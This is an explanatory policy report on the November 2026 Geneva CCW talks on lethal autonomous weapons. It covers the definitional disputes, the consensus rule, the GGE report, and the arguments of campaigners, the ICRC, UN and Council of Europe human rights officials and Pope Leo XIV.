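# Reactions of Campaigners, Human Rights Bodies and the Press to the November 2026 UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons

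## What are autonomous weapons, and who was negotiating about them in Geneva?

An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. Campaigners call these weapons "killer robots", while the term in United Nations documents is "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS). Governments have discussed them in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. From 16 to 21 November 2026, the parties to the treaty held a Review Conference, which normally takes place every five years to review the treaty and decide on new work. They had to decide whether to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028 but left open whether it would be legally binding. *Geneva talks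 on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reported that they had failed to agree on a mandate for a legally binding ban.

### The weapons

Whether a weapon is autonomous depends on whether a person or software picks the target. A small drone with a camera and an explosive charge is an ordinary weapon when a pilot flies it by remote control, finds a truck on the video and steers the drone into it. If the enemy jams the radio link, the drone can still follow and hit a truck that the pilot marked on the screen beforehand. Software does the steering, but a person chose the truck. The drone selects its own target only in a third use, in which the crew send it over a stretch of road with the instruction to attack any military truck it finds. At launch, nobody knows which truck that will be, or whether there is one. The software compares the camera image with stored patterns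 and picks a vehicle, and the drone dives at it.

Other systems work the same way with different sensors. Human Rights Watch's press release *UN* (2025) lists cameras, radar signatures and heat shapes among the inputs, and notes that no operator has to approve the shot.

Even when the drone searches for a target on its own, people have already chosen the road, the hour and the kind of vehicle. Sari (2026) argues that because people narrow down the possibilities in this way, neither identifying nor selecting a target is fully automated, even in a genuinely autonomous system. Sari therefore thinks a definition should rest on how the work is divided between operator and system. The states' working group in Geneva, the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), provisionally agreed in 2025 that a weapon can count as autonomous even if an operator has set the parameters of its targets.

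The GGE debated where to draw the line between a marked truck and "any truck" until its last evening. On 4 September 2026 its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, read an understanding into the record, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. If the people planning an attack have themselves determined a specific group of targets, such as a formation they have identified, the system does not count as choosing the targets. If they name only a class of targets and the system works out which members of it to attack, the system falls within the definition. The chair added that a system's capability counts, whatever its designers intended. On a strict reading, the drone in the example would therefore be an autonomous weapons system as soon as its software could pick targets, even while a pilot was flying it by hand.

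Real cases can be less clear-cut than the example. In Asia Times, the academics Elke Schwarz and Jessica Dorsey cite a report of a Russian drone that operators sent to a petrol station, where its software chose which part to hit.

States also disagreed about individual words in the definition. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal", according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. Most other states wanted to remove it because it might create a loophole for weapons that injure people or damage objects. The GGE compromised by keeping the word and adding that non-lethal use does not exempt a system. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require that a weapon "identify" targets as well as select and engage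 them, because they feared it would otherwise cover guided missiles. New Zealand, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, among others, thought this might narrow the definition too much. Bruun and colleagues attribute such disagreements to the states' own interests in how many weapons a future instrument would cover.

A decision-support system, unlike an autonomous weapon, suggests targets to people, who then decide whether to attack. If a program flags a building, an officer approves the strike and a pilot carries it out, nobody has used an autonomous weapon, even if the officer took only a few seconds to decide. Such quick approvals worry many critics. Schwarz and Dorsey accept that this software already shapes how people see targets, but they distinguish influencing a human judgement from taking over the targeting itself. By contrast, *Defining Autonomy*, published by the Washington think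 tank CSIS, argues that software which fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. For now the distinction matters when reading the news, because a report about target-suggesting software in Gaza or Iran is not evidence that a weapon chose its own target there.

### The treaty and its consensus practice

The CCW has 128 parties. The main treaty provides a framework, and the restrictions are in five protocols on subjects from landmines to incendiary weapons. Each protocol is a separate binding agreement that states choose whether to join. Supporters of new rules often cite Protocol IV, on blinding lasers, which states adopted before the weapon was in wide use. *A key opportunity to prevent the development of unacceptable autonomous weapons*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), presents it as proof that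 early regulation can work. Rules on autonomous weapons would most naturally become a sixth protocol. Fourteen states, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, had submitted a draft "Protocol VI" to the GGE in 2023.

CCW meetings take decisions by consensus, without a vote. The chair asks for objections, and a proposal is adopted only if no party raises one. Otherwise it fails or goes back for redrafting. A state that dislikes a proposed protocol can therefore stop the others from writing it, as well as decline to join once it exists. Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of having repeatedly used the consensus rule to block negotiations on a binding instrument.

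Delegations usually don't need to veto a text, because the draft is changed first to avoid an expected objection. At the GGE's final session, for example, some delegations would not accept the word "shall" in a paragraph on manufacturing and related matters, because it sounded to them like treaty language. The chair feared that "should" would weaken states' existing obligations and so removed the paragraph, according to the transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Austria and Brazil regretted the removal but accepted it.

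Deciding by consensus does have advantages. If a text is adopted this way, none of Russia, China and the United States, the states whose weapons any rules would most need to cover, has opposed it. Bruun and colleagues found that in 2025 most states still regarded the CCW as the best forum. Under Article 8 of the treaty, a majority of the parties can also have a conference convened to negotiate a protocol, so a single state cannot stop negotiations from starting. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) recommended this route if consensus failed.

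### From the first meeting to the September 2026 report

The talks began with three informal meetings of experts, in 2014, 2015 and 2016. After the third, the parties created the GGE, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts, and it first met in 2017. Despite its name, it consists of state delegations, with observers attending. In 2019 it adopted eleven guiding principles. They affirm that human responsibility cannot pass to a machine and that international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, applies in full to these weapons. That law includes the duties to distinguish civilians from fighters and to avoid disproportionate civilian harm.

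The agreement on principles left open whether new rules were needed. In 2023 the parties gave the GGE a mandate to formulate, by 2026, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last phrase made the mandate possible because states that wanted a treaty could treat the elements as a first draft, while the others could use them for a political declaration or take them no further.

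To carry out the mandate, the chair, In den Bosch, introduced the rolling text in 2024. It was a working draft of possible rules, which the chair revised from session to session in response to delegations' comments. It had five parts: a description of the weapons; the law that already applies; prohibitions and limits; precautions such as legal reviews, testing and training; and responsibility. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opened with a warning that no part of it had consensus until the whole text did.

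The core of the December draft followed the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons outright and regulate all others. This structure has wide support, but there is no wide agreement on which weapons to prohibit. Under the draft, states could not use systems that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or are otherwise incapable of lawful use. Existing law already forbids such use, so this ban would mostly spell out states' current obligations. The draft also ruled out systems whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit, though again only "as required by IHL". The ICRC asks for a wider ban, on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on any that target people directly. For weapons that remained lawful, the draft called for limits on the types of target, the duration and area of an operation and the number of attacks, and for a way to switch the weapon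 off in time.

The other long argument was about the role of people. Campaigners want "meaningful human control", which means that a person must understand and be able to govern a weapon's target, place, time and effects. The phrase is widely used outside the campaign, and the ICRC put it in the title of a statement during the November conference (ICRC, *Autonomous weapons*, 2026). Several governments dislike it. The United States has consistently opposed it as a fixed formula, according to *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. In den Bosch's substitute was "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which lets the amount of control vary with the situation, so a drone over open sea may need less supervision than one over a town.

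Most states endorsed the substitute, but they disagreed about its legal status. Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC held that the law of armed conflict already implicitly requires such control, in which case every state is already bound and a treaty would only make the duty explicit. The United States held that control and judgement are useful ways of complying with the law but are not themselves legal duties, in which case no such duty exists until states create one. By the final session the wording had shrunk to "control and human judgment". Turkey put on record that it understood these words to set no new legal standard and to require no constant, direct control.

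The GGE adopted its final report by consensus that night. Before the last round the chair had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic custom for finishing late without missing a deadline, which is probably why some accounts date the agreement to 4 September and others to 5 September. The following week, in den Bosch presented the report to a preparatory meeting and called it "a monumental result", according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report describes the weapons, affirms the law, calls for human control and lists precautions.

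In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch blames Russia and the United States, among others, for cuts to references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The December draft supports part of this account, since it mentioned design, development and ethics. But it already lacked the references to predictability and the other three properties, and Acheson (2026) noted in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that observers complained about the omission in January. A later draft must have restored at least some of these references before delegations removed them in the final negotiations. Austria, which wants a treaty, also spoke of important deletions and of last-minute changes by a few delegations, without naming the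 delegations.

Even so, Austria and Human Rights Watch both thought the report a sufficient basis for negotiating. By the campaign's count, 76 states now supported that step, including 70 parties to the CCW. Those 70 were a majority of the parties, but decisions required consensus. France pointed out that the text was not a treaty, and Turkey said the group's work should not become the basis for one. The report recommended only that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide, by consensus, how the work should continue.

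### The organisations and offices

Stop Killer Robots is a coalition of more than 300 organisations, formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. Its *About Us* page gives its purpose as a new international treaty to prohibit and regulate autonomous weapons. The coalition will therefore see any conference that ends without a mandate for a treaty as a failure or, at best, a delay.

Human Rights Watch, which investigates abuses around the world, co-founded the Stop Killer Robots coalition, coordinated it until 2021 and still sits on its steering committee. Amnesty International is also on the committee. Verity Coyle, deputy director for arms in Human Rights Watch's Crisis, Conflict and Arms Division, speaks for the organization on autonomous weapons. Coyle came from Amnesty and has also worked on the Stop Killer Robots campaign, according to the Human Rights Watch staff profile *Verity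 Coyle*.

Human Rights Watch and Amnesty are members of the Stop Killer Robots coalition, so if all three condemn the same decision, that should count as one campaign's position rather than three separate assessments. Their reporting from the talks is often the most detailed available, and much of it agrees with the transcripts, but they judge the talks as a party to the argument.

The ICRC is not part of the coalition. States have given it a special role under the Geneva Conventions to protect victims of war and promote the law of armed conflict. It attends the CCW as an observer, so it can suggest wording but cannot block a decision. The compromise over "lethal" grew out of an ICRC suggestion. Its legal expertise gives its reading of a text particular weight, but it has also taken a side on whether there should be a treaty. It called on states to launch negotiations on a new protocol in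 2026. Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director of Stop Killer Robots, worked at the ICRC before joining the campaign in January 2025.

The Council of Europe Commissioner for Human Rights, Michael O'Flaherty, has no part in the CCW's decisions. The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. Its commissioner is an independent official who visits countries, reports and advises but cannot give binding orders. His office works on human rights law, which also covers policing and borders in peacetime, while the Geneva talks have dealt mainly with the law of armed conflict.

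The Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, has a different standing from all of these because it conducts diplomacy as a sovereign entity and is a party to the CCW. Its delegation negotiates alongside those of states and could, in principle, block consensus as any of them could. It has long supported binding rules on autonomous weapons. Pope Leo XIV, its head since May 2025, also speaks as a religious leader, to a far larger audience than the one that follows disarmament meetings.

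## What did campaigners want the conference to decide, and what did opponents answer?

Campaigners wanted the Review Conference to adopt a mandate to negotiate a legally binding instrument, whereas the GGE's old mandate had left the nature of the instrument open. Stop Killer Robots made the strictest demand, writing in its August briefing that "nothing less than a move to negotiating a legally binding instrument is acceptable". The coalition rejected further discussion to seek wider agreement, arguing that states could settle their remaining differences while they negotiated. It also wanted a time limit and considered one year enough.

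Human Rights Watch asked for the same mandate in September but set no time limit. On 12 November, four days before the conference opened, its *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failing to act decisively would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Common Dreams' *Rights Groups Call for UN Member States to Back Treaty* (2026) reported that Amnesty International and other rights groups also called for a treaty that week, and quoted an Amnesty programme director demanding "meaningful constraints" now. The ICRC wanted states to use the conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol but did not say when these should end.

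The ICRC's paper mentions no route other than a CCW protocol. Stop Killer Robots also asked for a protocol first, but it thought starting negotiations mattered more than the forum, and it urged willing states to go ahead without the others if necessary. All four organisations wanted negotiations that would produce binding law, but only Stop Killer Robots had said how long they should take.

### Guterres's deadline

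In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called on states to start negotiating a binding treaty and to conclude the negotiations by 2026.

Later accounts are often unclear on this. Stop Killer Robots (2024) told a CCW meeting that the two leaders had challenged states to "negotiate new international law" by 2026, which could mean either starting or finishing negotiations. The coalition's report on the same meeting, *First CCW meeting after UNGA resolution maintains status quo* (2024), says more precisely that Guterres asked states to "conclude" negotiations by then. A UN representative likewise told the GGE that Guterres wanted the "conclusion" of a binding instrument, according to a United Nations transcript. CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots* takes the date to mean the end of 2026.

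The GGE's chair, In den Bosch, gave a different year in a speech published by Netherlands and You as *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. The chair said that Guterres and Spoljaric wanted agreement on a binding instrument "preferably before the end of 2025", and noted that this went beyond the group's mandate. States had used the same phrase about the GGE's own work, so the chair may have confused the two deadlines.

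By the summer of 2026 it was too late to meet the original deadline. On 25 August Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal but asked for less. They said the year "must mark a turning point" and the November conference offered "the clearest path available" towards binding rules, according to the Associated Press story in ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). They warned that the world was close to crossing a moral line, the "autonomous targeting of humans by machines", and noted that scientists and engineers who build these systems had also asked for limits.

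Even if the conference had given Stop Killer Robots everything it asked for, a treaty would have followed in late 2027 at the earliest, too late for Guterres's timetable. States had lost the chance to meet that timetable during the previous three years, when they gave the GGE a mandate that did not include negotiating a treaty.

### Which weapons to ban and which to restrict

None of these organisations asked the conference to outlaw every autonomous weapon, although headlines about a "killer robot ban" suggest otherwise, and the ICRC explicitly rules out a total ban. It wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable and those that target people directly. The Citizen's *World must rein in autonomous weapons* (2026) reported the same two bans in August. For all other autonomous weapons, the ICRC wants limits on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale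 of use.

These rules would allow an army to send the drone that hunts for military trucks over a short stretch of front line for half an hour, if its users could predict what it would do there. They would not allow the army to leave it circling for a day over a region where civilians drive similar trucks. If the army loaded software that searched for soldiers instead of trucks, the drone would be illegal everywhere.

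Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch also want a ban on systems that target people. Human Rights Watch argues for the ban partly on grounds of dignity. In a submission to Guterres, Human Rights Watch (2024) objected that such weapons reduce people to data points and quoted the late UN investigator Christof Heyns, who wrote that the victims "become zeros and ones". This objection would apply even if the software never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

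Neither Stop Killer Robots nor Human Rights Watch made a ban on targeting people a condition for starting negotiations. Stop Killer Robots listed it among the matters to take up during the negotiations. Bonnie Docherty, speaking for Human Rights Watch at the GGE on 1 September, said that the ban and references to human rights law could both wait until then (Human Rights Watch, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts*, 2026). The two organisations probably had little choice. The draft rules contained no such ban, and the British group Article 36, in *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree*, thought this unlikely to change soon. The ICRC's paper is a little misleading here, because it describes the ban as part of a "widely supported" two-tier approach, although only the two-tier structure has wide support.

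The organisations also differ in how far beyond the battlefield they want rules to reach. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) assesses autonomous weapons under human rights law, which applies in peacetime as well as in war, because the organisation expects police forces to use them. Amnesty International's *More than 30 countries call for international legal controls on killer robots* (2023) calls for legal limits on producing as well as using the weapons, and also raises concerns about growing autonomy in police and security equipment. A CCW protocol would deal mainly with armed conflict, so even complete success in Geneva might have left police use largely unaffected.

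### Why Human Rights Watch accepted a weakened text

On 1 September Docherty urged the GGE to adopt its draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and said anything less would undo twelve years of progress. She wanted states to keep the provisions that a responsible chain of command should oversee each system, so that a person could assess legal obligations and ethical considerations, and that only a human should be able to change the target or the mission. The draft should also keep its references to bias, to applicable international law in general, and to weapons that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Docherty also wanted the word "human" attached to both "judgment" and "control".

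The GGE dropped several of these within the week, including the references to ethics and predictability. Human Rights Watch reported that the final version also referred only to international humanitarian law, rather than to international law in general. In the final phrase, "control and human judgment", "human" modifies only "judgment". By Docherty's standard, states had undone some of their progress.

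Human Rights Watch nevertheless called the result "a sufficient foundation for launching negotiations". It pointed out that the text still described the weapons, stated that complying with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricted systems that cannot comply. Negotiators could start from these elements and add the missing parts, as Docherty had proposed for the ban on targeting people. Rejecting the text would also have meant giving up the only one that no party had objected to.

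This seems right, since a starting text doesn't have to be a good treaty. But some delegations found the text easier to accept because it wasn't a treaty. According to the United Nations transcript, Portugal said on 3 September, while delegations were still discussing the draft, that they had more room for flexibility because the group was not negotiating a treaty or developing new law. A government that accepts a sentence as a description may not accept it as an obligation. Under consensus, campaigners could restore the deleted passages only if the states that had insisted on deleting them agreed.

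In the same transcript, Switzerland and the United States both praised the draft but were far apart on what it should lead to. Switzerland asked whether the draft was legally sound, whether it kept both prohibitions and regulations, and whether it gave a robust basis for moving beyond the present talks to "the next phase of work". The American delegate borrowed these tests, reworded the third as whether the text could "move the conversation forward", and found the draft satisfactory on the second and third. The United States did not appear to object to the two-tier structure, but it had not agreed to turn it into a treaty.

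### Is existing law enough?

Nobody at the talks seriously disputes that existing law applies to autonomous weapons. The General Assembly affirmed this again in December 2025, in a resolution that names the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law (UN General Assembly's *Sistemas de armas autónomos letales* (2025)). Russia, the United States, Israel and others have argued that this law is sufficient.

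Opponents argue that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons, because it mostly regulates what people do with weapons, whatever the technology. A commander has the same duties towards civilians when using a rifle as when using a drone that finds its own target. A commander who launches such a drone over a crowded town without knowing what it is likely to hit is already breaking the law. The law also forbids any use of a weapon that nobody can direct at a military target. States and individuals remain responsible when software picks the target, because the legal duties are still theirs. On this view, a treaty would either repeat existing law and add nothing, or prohibit attacks that are lawful today, which its supporters would have to justify separately.

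Opponents also see a risk that if diplomats restate a legal rule loosely, governments may later disagree about whether the rule has changed. In September, the American delegate mainly asked that the report state legal principles accurately and clearly mark anything that was not law. According to a second United Nations transcript, Turkey accepted the word "must" in the report only where it reflected obligations that each state already had. It said its acceptance did not make these passages customary law, which can bind states that have not joined a particular treaty.

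Campaigners have long rejected this position. Human Rights Watch (2021) called existing law "not adequate", and the ICRC writes that humanitarian law restricts autonomous weapons but "does not provide all the answers". Disagreements between governments support the campaigners. Austria and the United States differ over whether the law already implies human control, so an officer who wants to know how closely to supervise a drone would get different answers from the two governments.

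Weapons reviews are another example. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) points out that many states must review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. Turkey and the United States have not joined that protocol, so "existing law" requires more of some armies than of others. A new protocol could set one standard for every state that joined it.

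The ICRC's view that the law already implies human control makes a treaty harder to argue for, because an opponent could reply that guidelines would be enough to spell out that duty. That reply would not work for limits on area or duration, because no general treaty rule sets a maximum number of hours or square kilometres.

On accountability, each side is partly right. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) told the GGE that real accountability is possible only with meaningful human control. If an officer launches a properly tested drone at a military column and it hits an ambulance for a reason nobody could have foreseen, the state may still be responsible, as opponents say. But a court would struggle to convict the officer of a war crime, since most such crimes require intent or at least recklessness. A rule against unpredictable weapons would shift the question to whether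 the officer understood the drone well enough when deciding to launch it.

Campaigners have a weaker answer to the problem of compliance. An army that ignores the present law may ignore a new protocol too, and a state that dislikes the protocol need not join it. The ICRC cites the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions as evidence that bans work, but the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel have joined neither. Although the treaties may have made these weapons less acceptable even in states that did not join, they did not bind the armies that matter most in this debate.

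The ICRC also tries to persuade governments that worry about their arms industries, arguing that clear rules would help developers avoid costly redesigns and legal risks. That may appeal to a company that sells to many countries, but it does less to address Turkey's concerns. Turkey wanted it on record that the report should not restrict legitimate research or require anyone to share source code or training data.

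This leaves the dispute over targeting people unsettled. Existing law lets an army attack enemy soldiers with any lawful weapon, so a ban on machines that select soldiers as targets would be a new rule. Campaigners want the ban because they think the law should not permit such machines, and opponents who reply that the law does permit them have not addressed that argument.

### Are the definitions too unsettled?

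Another objection is that states cannot sensibly negotiate limits on a weapon they have not defined. A loose definition might cover defensive systems that armies have used for decades. The GGE's description leaves much open. On the last day of the talks the chair called it a "working characterization", and Turkey stressed that it left states free to reach other understandings later. The description is also broad, because it is based on a system's capability. A government with many automated systems has reason to ask which of them a treaty would cover before it agrees to negotiate.

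Stop Killer Robots replies that states should reach further agreement through negotiations. This is reasonable, because working out definitions is a large part of what treaty negotiators do. By September the GGE had adopted a description by consensus, so opponents could no longer say there was nothing to start from. Under a two-tier treaty, a broad definition would not by itself ban anything. An air-defence system that fell within it could stay in use under limits on its targets, area and duration.

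The answer works less well for the ban that campaigners most want to add. If a treaty prohibited systems that target people, negotiators would have to decide whether a drone that attacks occupied trucks targets the vehicles or the soldiers inside. The ICRC's wording, which covers weapons that target humans "directly", suggests that trucks would remain permissible targets. Negotiators might still question whether motorcycles would, since hitting a motorcycle is much the same as hitting its rider. Campaigners made the talks easier to start by leaving this ban for later, but they also postponed the hardest question of definition.

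### Could autonomy make attacks more precise?

American, Russian and Israeli diplomats have argued for years that autonomy could reduce civilian harm. The United States made this case in a 2018 paper to the GGE, whose examples included munitions that deactivate or destroy themselves and software that makes soldiers more aware of nearby civilians. Russia has pointed to the mistakes that human operators make because of their mental or physical condition. A machine does not panic or get tired, and it does not have to fire early to protect itself, so an army could let it wait for a clearer view of the target. If a drone with these advantages hit fewer civilians than a frightened soldier or an unguided shell would, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths.

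Human Rights Watch (2025) told a UN meeting in New York that even if autonomous weapons became better at distinguishing civilians from fighters, they would still find it hard to judge proportionality. This judgement means deciding, case by case and as the situation changes, whether the expected civilian harm is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Recognising a tank is a different task from deciding whether destroying it is worth the danger to a family sheltering next to it. Amnesty adds that a machine cannot refuse an illegal order and might not recognise an attempt to surrender.

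An opponent could answer that the weapon does not need to make this judgement, because the commander can make it before launch. That is plausible for a drone searching open desert for twenty minutes. It becomes less plausible the longer the drone searches and the more people move through the area, because the commander's estimate goes out of date. The proportionality objection is therefore strong against weapons with wide freedom to search but weak against tightly limited ones. Campaigners make much the same distinction in their own proposals, which would permit many tightly limited weapons.

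The ICRC instead argues from experience that promoters of new weapons often promise more humane and precise warfare, but today's most technologically advanced conflicts have brought "widespread and indiscriminate devastation". This is a good reason to distrust the promise, though it doesn't show that autonomy makes attacks less precise. Armies may cause devastation with accurate weapons if they choose many targets or tolerate high civilian losses. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare autonomous and human-directed attacks under similar conditions, and neither side in Geneva bases its case on such a comparison.

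Human Rights Watch also replies, citing the ICRC, that autonomous weapons could make escalation more likely and lower the threshold for going to war. Governments that risk fewer of their own soldiers might fight more often, so weapons that harm fewer civilians in each attack could still harm more overall.

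## What did human rights officials and Pope Leo XIV say before the talks?

Three prominent figures outside the campaign appealed to governments in the weeks before the conference. Pope Leo XIV spoke on 30 October. On 13 November, the Friday before delegates met, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, Volker Türk, and the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, Michael O'Flaherty, each published a statement. Their demands overlapped with the campaigners', but their reasons were partly different. Türk and O'Flaherty argued from human rights law, while the Pope made the moral argument that machines are tools and that people must not leave decisions about life and death to them.

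### Türk's two bans

Türk heads the UN human rights office, which monitors and reports on abuses but has no say in CCW decisions. He urged states to agree quickly on binding rules, as Haberler's *BM İnsan Hakları Yüksek Komiseri Türk, otonom silahlara acil bağlayıcı kural istedi* (2026) reported the same day. According to Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026), which carries a UN News report, Türk wanted to prohibit both autonomous weapons that target people, "either by design or in practice", and weapons whose functions and effects their users cannot fully understand, predict, explain and control.

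These resemble the ICRC's two bans, but Türk's versions may go further. The ICRC's wording seems to permit attacks on trucks with soldiers inside, but Türk's phrase "in practice" could rule them out. A drone that hits a moving truck usually hits its driver too, whatever its software is set to detect. Negotiators who adopted this wording would have to say when an attack on a vehicle counts as an attack on the people in it, or accept a ban on many of the uses armies want most.

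Türk's other ban would make predictability and explainability conditions for having such a weapon at all. Governments had removed references to both from the GGE's report ten weeks earlier. The word "fully" makes these conditions strict. Engineers can measure how often image-recognition software identifies a truck correctly, but they usually cannot trace why it classified a particular image as a truck. If "explain" means giving such a reason, the ban would cover most drones that find their targets by camera. If it means knowing how the weapon behaves over a given kind of terrain and when it tends to fail, a well-tested drone could be allowed, and the ban would differ little from the ICRC's.

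Türk's reasons were that machines do not understand the value of human life, cannot assess context as people can and cannot make the complex judgements that international law requires. Better software might weaken the last two points, at least in simple settings, but not the first. Türk also warned that the technology was developing fast and that autonomous weapons could soon be widely accessible. That is a good reason to act quickly, but a treaty may be of limited help because it would bind states directly and armed groups only indirectly, for example through limits on sales.

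In June, Türk had made a broader appeal to the UN Human Rights Council, saying that the UN had warned against lethal autonomous weapons for years and "this reality is now upon us", according to the AFP report in BSS's *Robot weapons must not become 'licence for atrocity crimes'* (2026). He also spoke of drones "creating a new circle of hell" in places such as the Democratic Republic of Congo. DW reported that he wanted a treaty on unmanned drones comparable to those on chemical weapons and cluster bombs. Since most drones have a human pilot, that demand went well beyond anything on the agenda in Geneva, while his November statement was much closer to what delegates could decide.

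When the conference opened on 16 November, Guterres called on it in a video message to move towards negotiating a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions". UN News also notes that 152 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on these weapons in December 2023, with four against and 11 abstentions, and describes the resolution as confirming that the weapons must comply with the laws of war. A government can agree with that and still reject a treaty, so the vote is weak evidence of support for what Türk and Guterres were asking for.

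### O'Flaherty and the limits of the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe's *AI in conflict* (2026) is a short commentary that O'Flaherty wrote for the general public, in a format the commissioner calls a "Shout Out". The full title continues with its demand, "the time to disarm AI is now". O'Flaherty opens by asking readers to imagine a dystopian world in which algorithmic profiling tracks individuals and turns the selection of military targets into an automated "factory of targets".

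This describes software that suggests targets. If an officer still approves each strike, it is a decision-support system, which the Geneva talks did not cover. That distinction matters less to a human rights official, because to profile possible targets an army has to collect data, such as movements and contacts, on a great many people who are not targets. It may therefore interfere with their privacy long before anyone fires. A treaty covering only autonomous weapons would not have addressed O'Flaherty's concern.

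The office of the Council of Europe's commissioner for human rights has little power to make governments follow its advice. The commissioner can visit countries, write reports, advise governments and submit comments in cases before the European Court of Human Rights, but cannot decide individual complaints or fine a government. The Council's Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, elects the commissioner for a single six-year term.

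The organisation also has little authority over weapons. Its founding statute of 1949 puts national defence outside its scope. Article 3 of its treaty on artificial intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, also excludes matters relating to national defence and lets states exempt activities that protect their national security interests. The treaty does apply to other public authorities, so a police force that bought a drone able to pick its own targets would in principle have to follow it, but an army would not.

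The European Convention on Human Rights has no general exception for defence, which makes it more useful to O'Flaherty than the AI treaty. It binds all 46 members of the Council, and the European Court has ruled many times on killings by soldiers. In wartime a state may suspend some of its obligations, but it can depart from the right to life only for deaths resulting from lawful acts of war.

The members disagreed about what to do in Geneva. In September 2025 France and Germany joined 40 other states in calling the GGE's draft a good enough basis for negotiations. The United Kingdom, which has long held that existing law is sufficient, did not join them. Turkey also opposed basing a treaty on the group's work. O'Flaherty's call was closest to the position of France and Germany.

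The commissioner had even less influence over the main opponents of a treaty. Human Rights Watch accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly blocking negotiations. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in March 2022, and the other three have never been members. Persuading Britain or Turkey would have helped, but would not have been enough under the consensus rule.

### How the human rights argument works

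The argument begins with the right to life. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, the main UN treaty on such rights, forbids states to kill people arbitrarily. In peacetime this means roughly that police may intentionally kill someone only when they have no other way to protect life. The test is looser in war. The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the law of armed conflict then determines whether a killing is arbitrary. If that law permits an army to attack a column of enemy soldiers, human rights law does not normally forbid the attack.

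The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, wrote in 2018 that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons unless it has been established that their use conforms with the right to life. A government would have to show this before deployment, instead of waiting for critics to show the opposite. Privacy International (2026), a British campaign group, similarly argued at UN talks on military AI in June that human rights law applies to the development of these systems as well as to their use.

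The European Court's best-known judgment on the subject shows how this could work. In 1988 British soldiers in Gibraltar shot dead three members of the IRA, the Irish armed group, because they mistakenly believed the three were about to set off a bomb. In 1995 the Court accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest, but ruled by ten votes to nine that the United Kingdom had violated the right to life, partly because the planners had not allowed enough for the possibility that their intelligence was wrong. A court could similarly ask what officers who launch a drone did in case the software misidentified someone, without having to find anyone who intended the death.

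Türk's reasons mainly concern the value of life and the judgement needed before taking it. But the demand that users be able to explain a weapon also matters after an attack. Under human rights law, a state must investigate killings by its agents. Investigators would normally ask the person who fired what they saw and why they fired. After an attack by an autonomous drone, nobody can answer those questions, so investigators need the images, the settings and the software version. The drone may have destroyed its records when it exploded, and it may have sent nothing back if the enemy was jamming its radio link.

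The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026), a Reuters report, cites rights groups' concern that such errors would be harder to prosecute as war crimes. They probably would be, but this is an objection to weapons that leave no usable record, and a state could require its manufacturers to build weapons that keep one. A surviving record may even be better evidence than a frightened soldier's memory.

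Victims and their families also have a right to a remedy, which may mean compensation, an admission of responsibility or both. The state that used the weapon owes them this whether or not a court convicts anyone. The practical difficulty is finding out whose drone it was and then finding a court that will hear the case. The European Court of Human Rights may not be able to. In 2021 it held that the Convention had not protected people from attacks during the active fighting between Russia and Georgia in 2008, although the duty to investigate still applied. It took a wider view in 2025, in a case Ukraine and the Netherlands brought against Russia, but it cannot judge anything Russia has done since September 2022, when Russia stopped being a party to the Convention.

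Software that decides who looks like a target can discriminate. If an army trains a program on footage of fighters who are nearly all young men carrying long objects, the program may rate a young farmer with a hoe as more dangerous than an older man with a hidden pistol. It may also misjudge people whose like hardly appeared in the footage, such as a person on crutches. O'Flaherty raised this problem with his opening image of algorithmic profiling, and Human Rights Watch wanted the GGE's draft to keep its provisions on bias.

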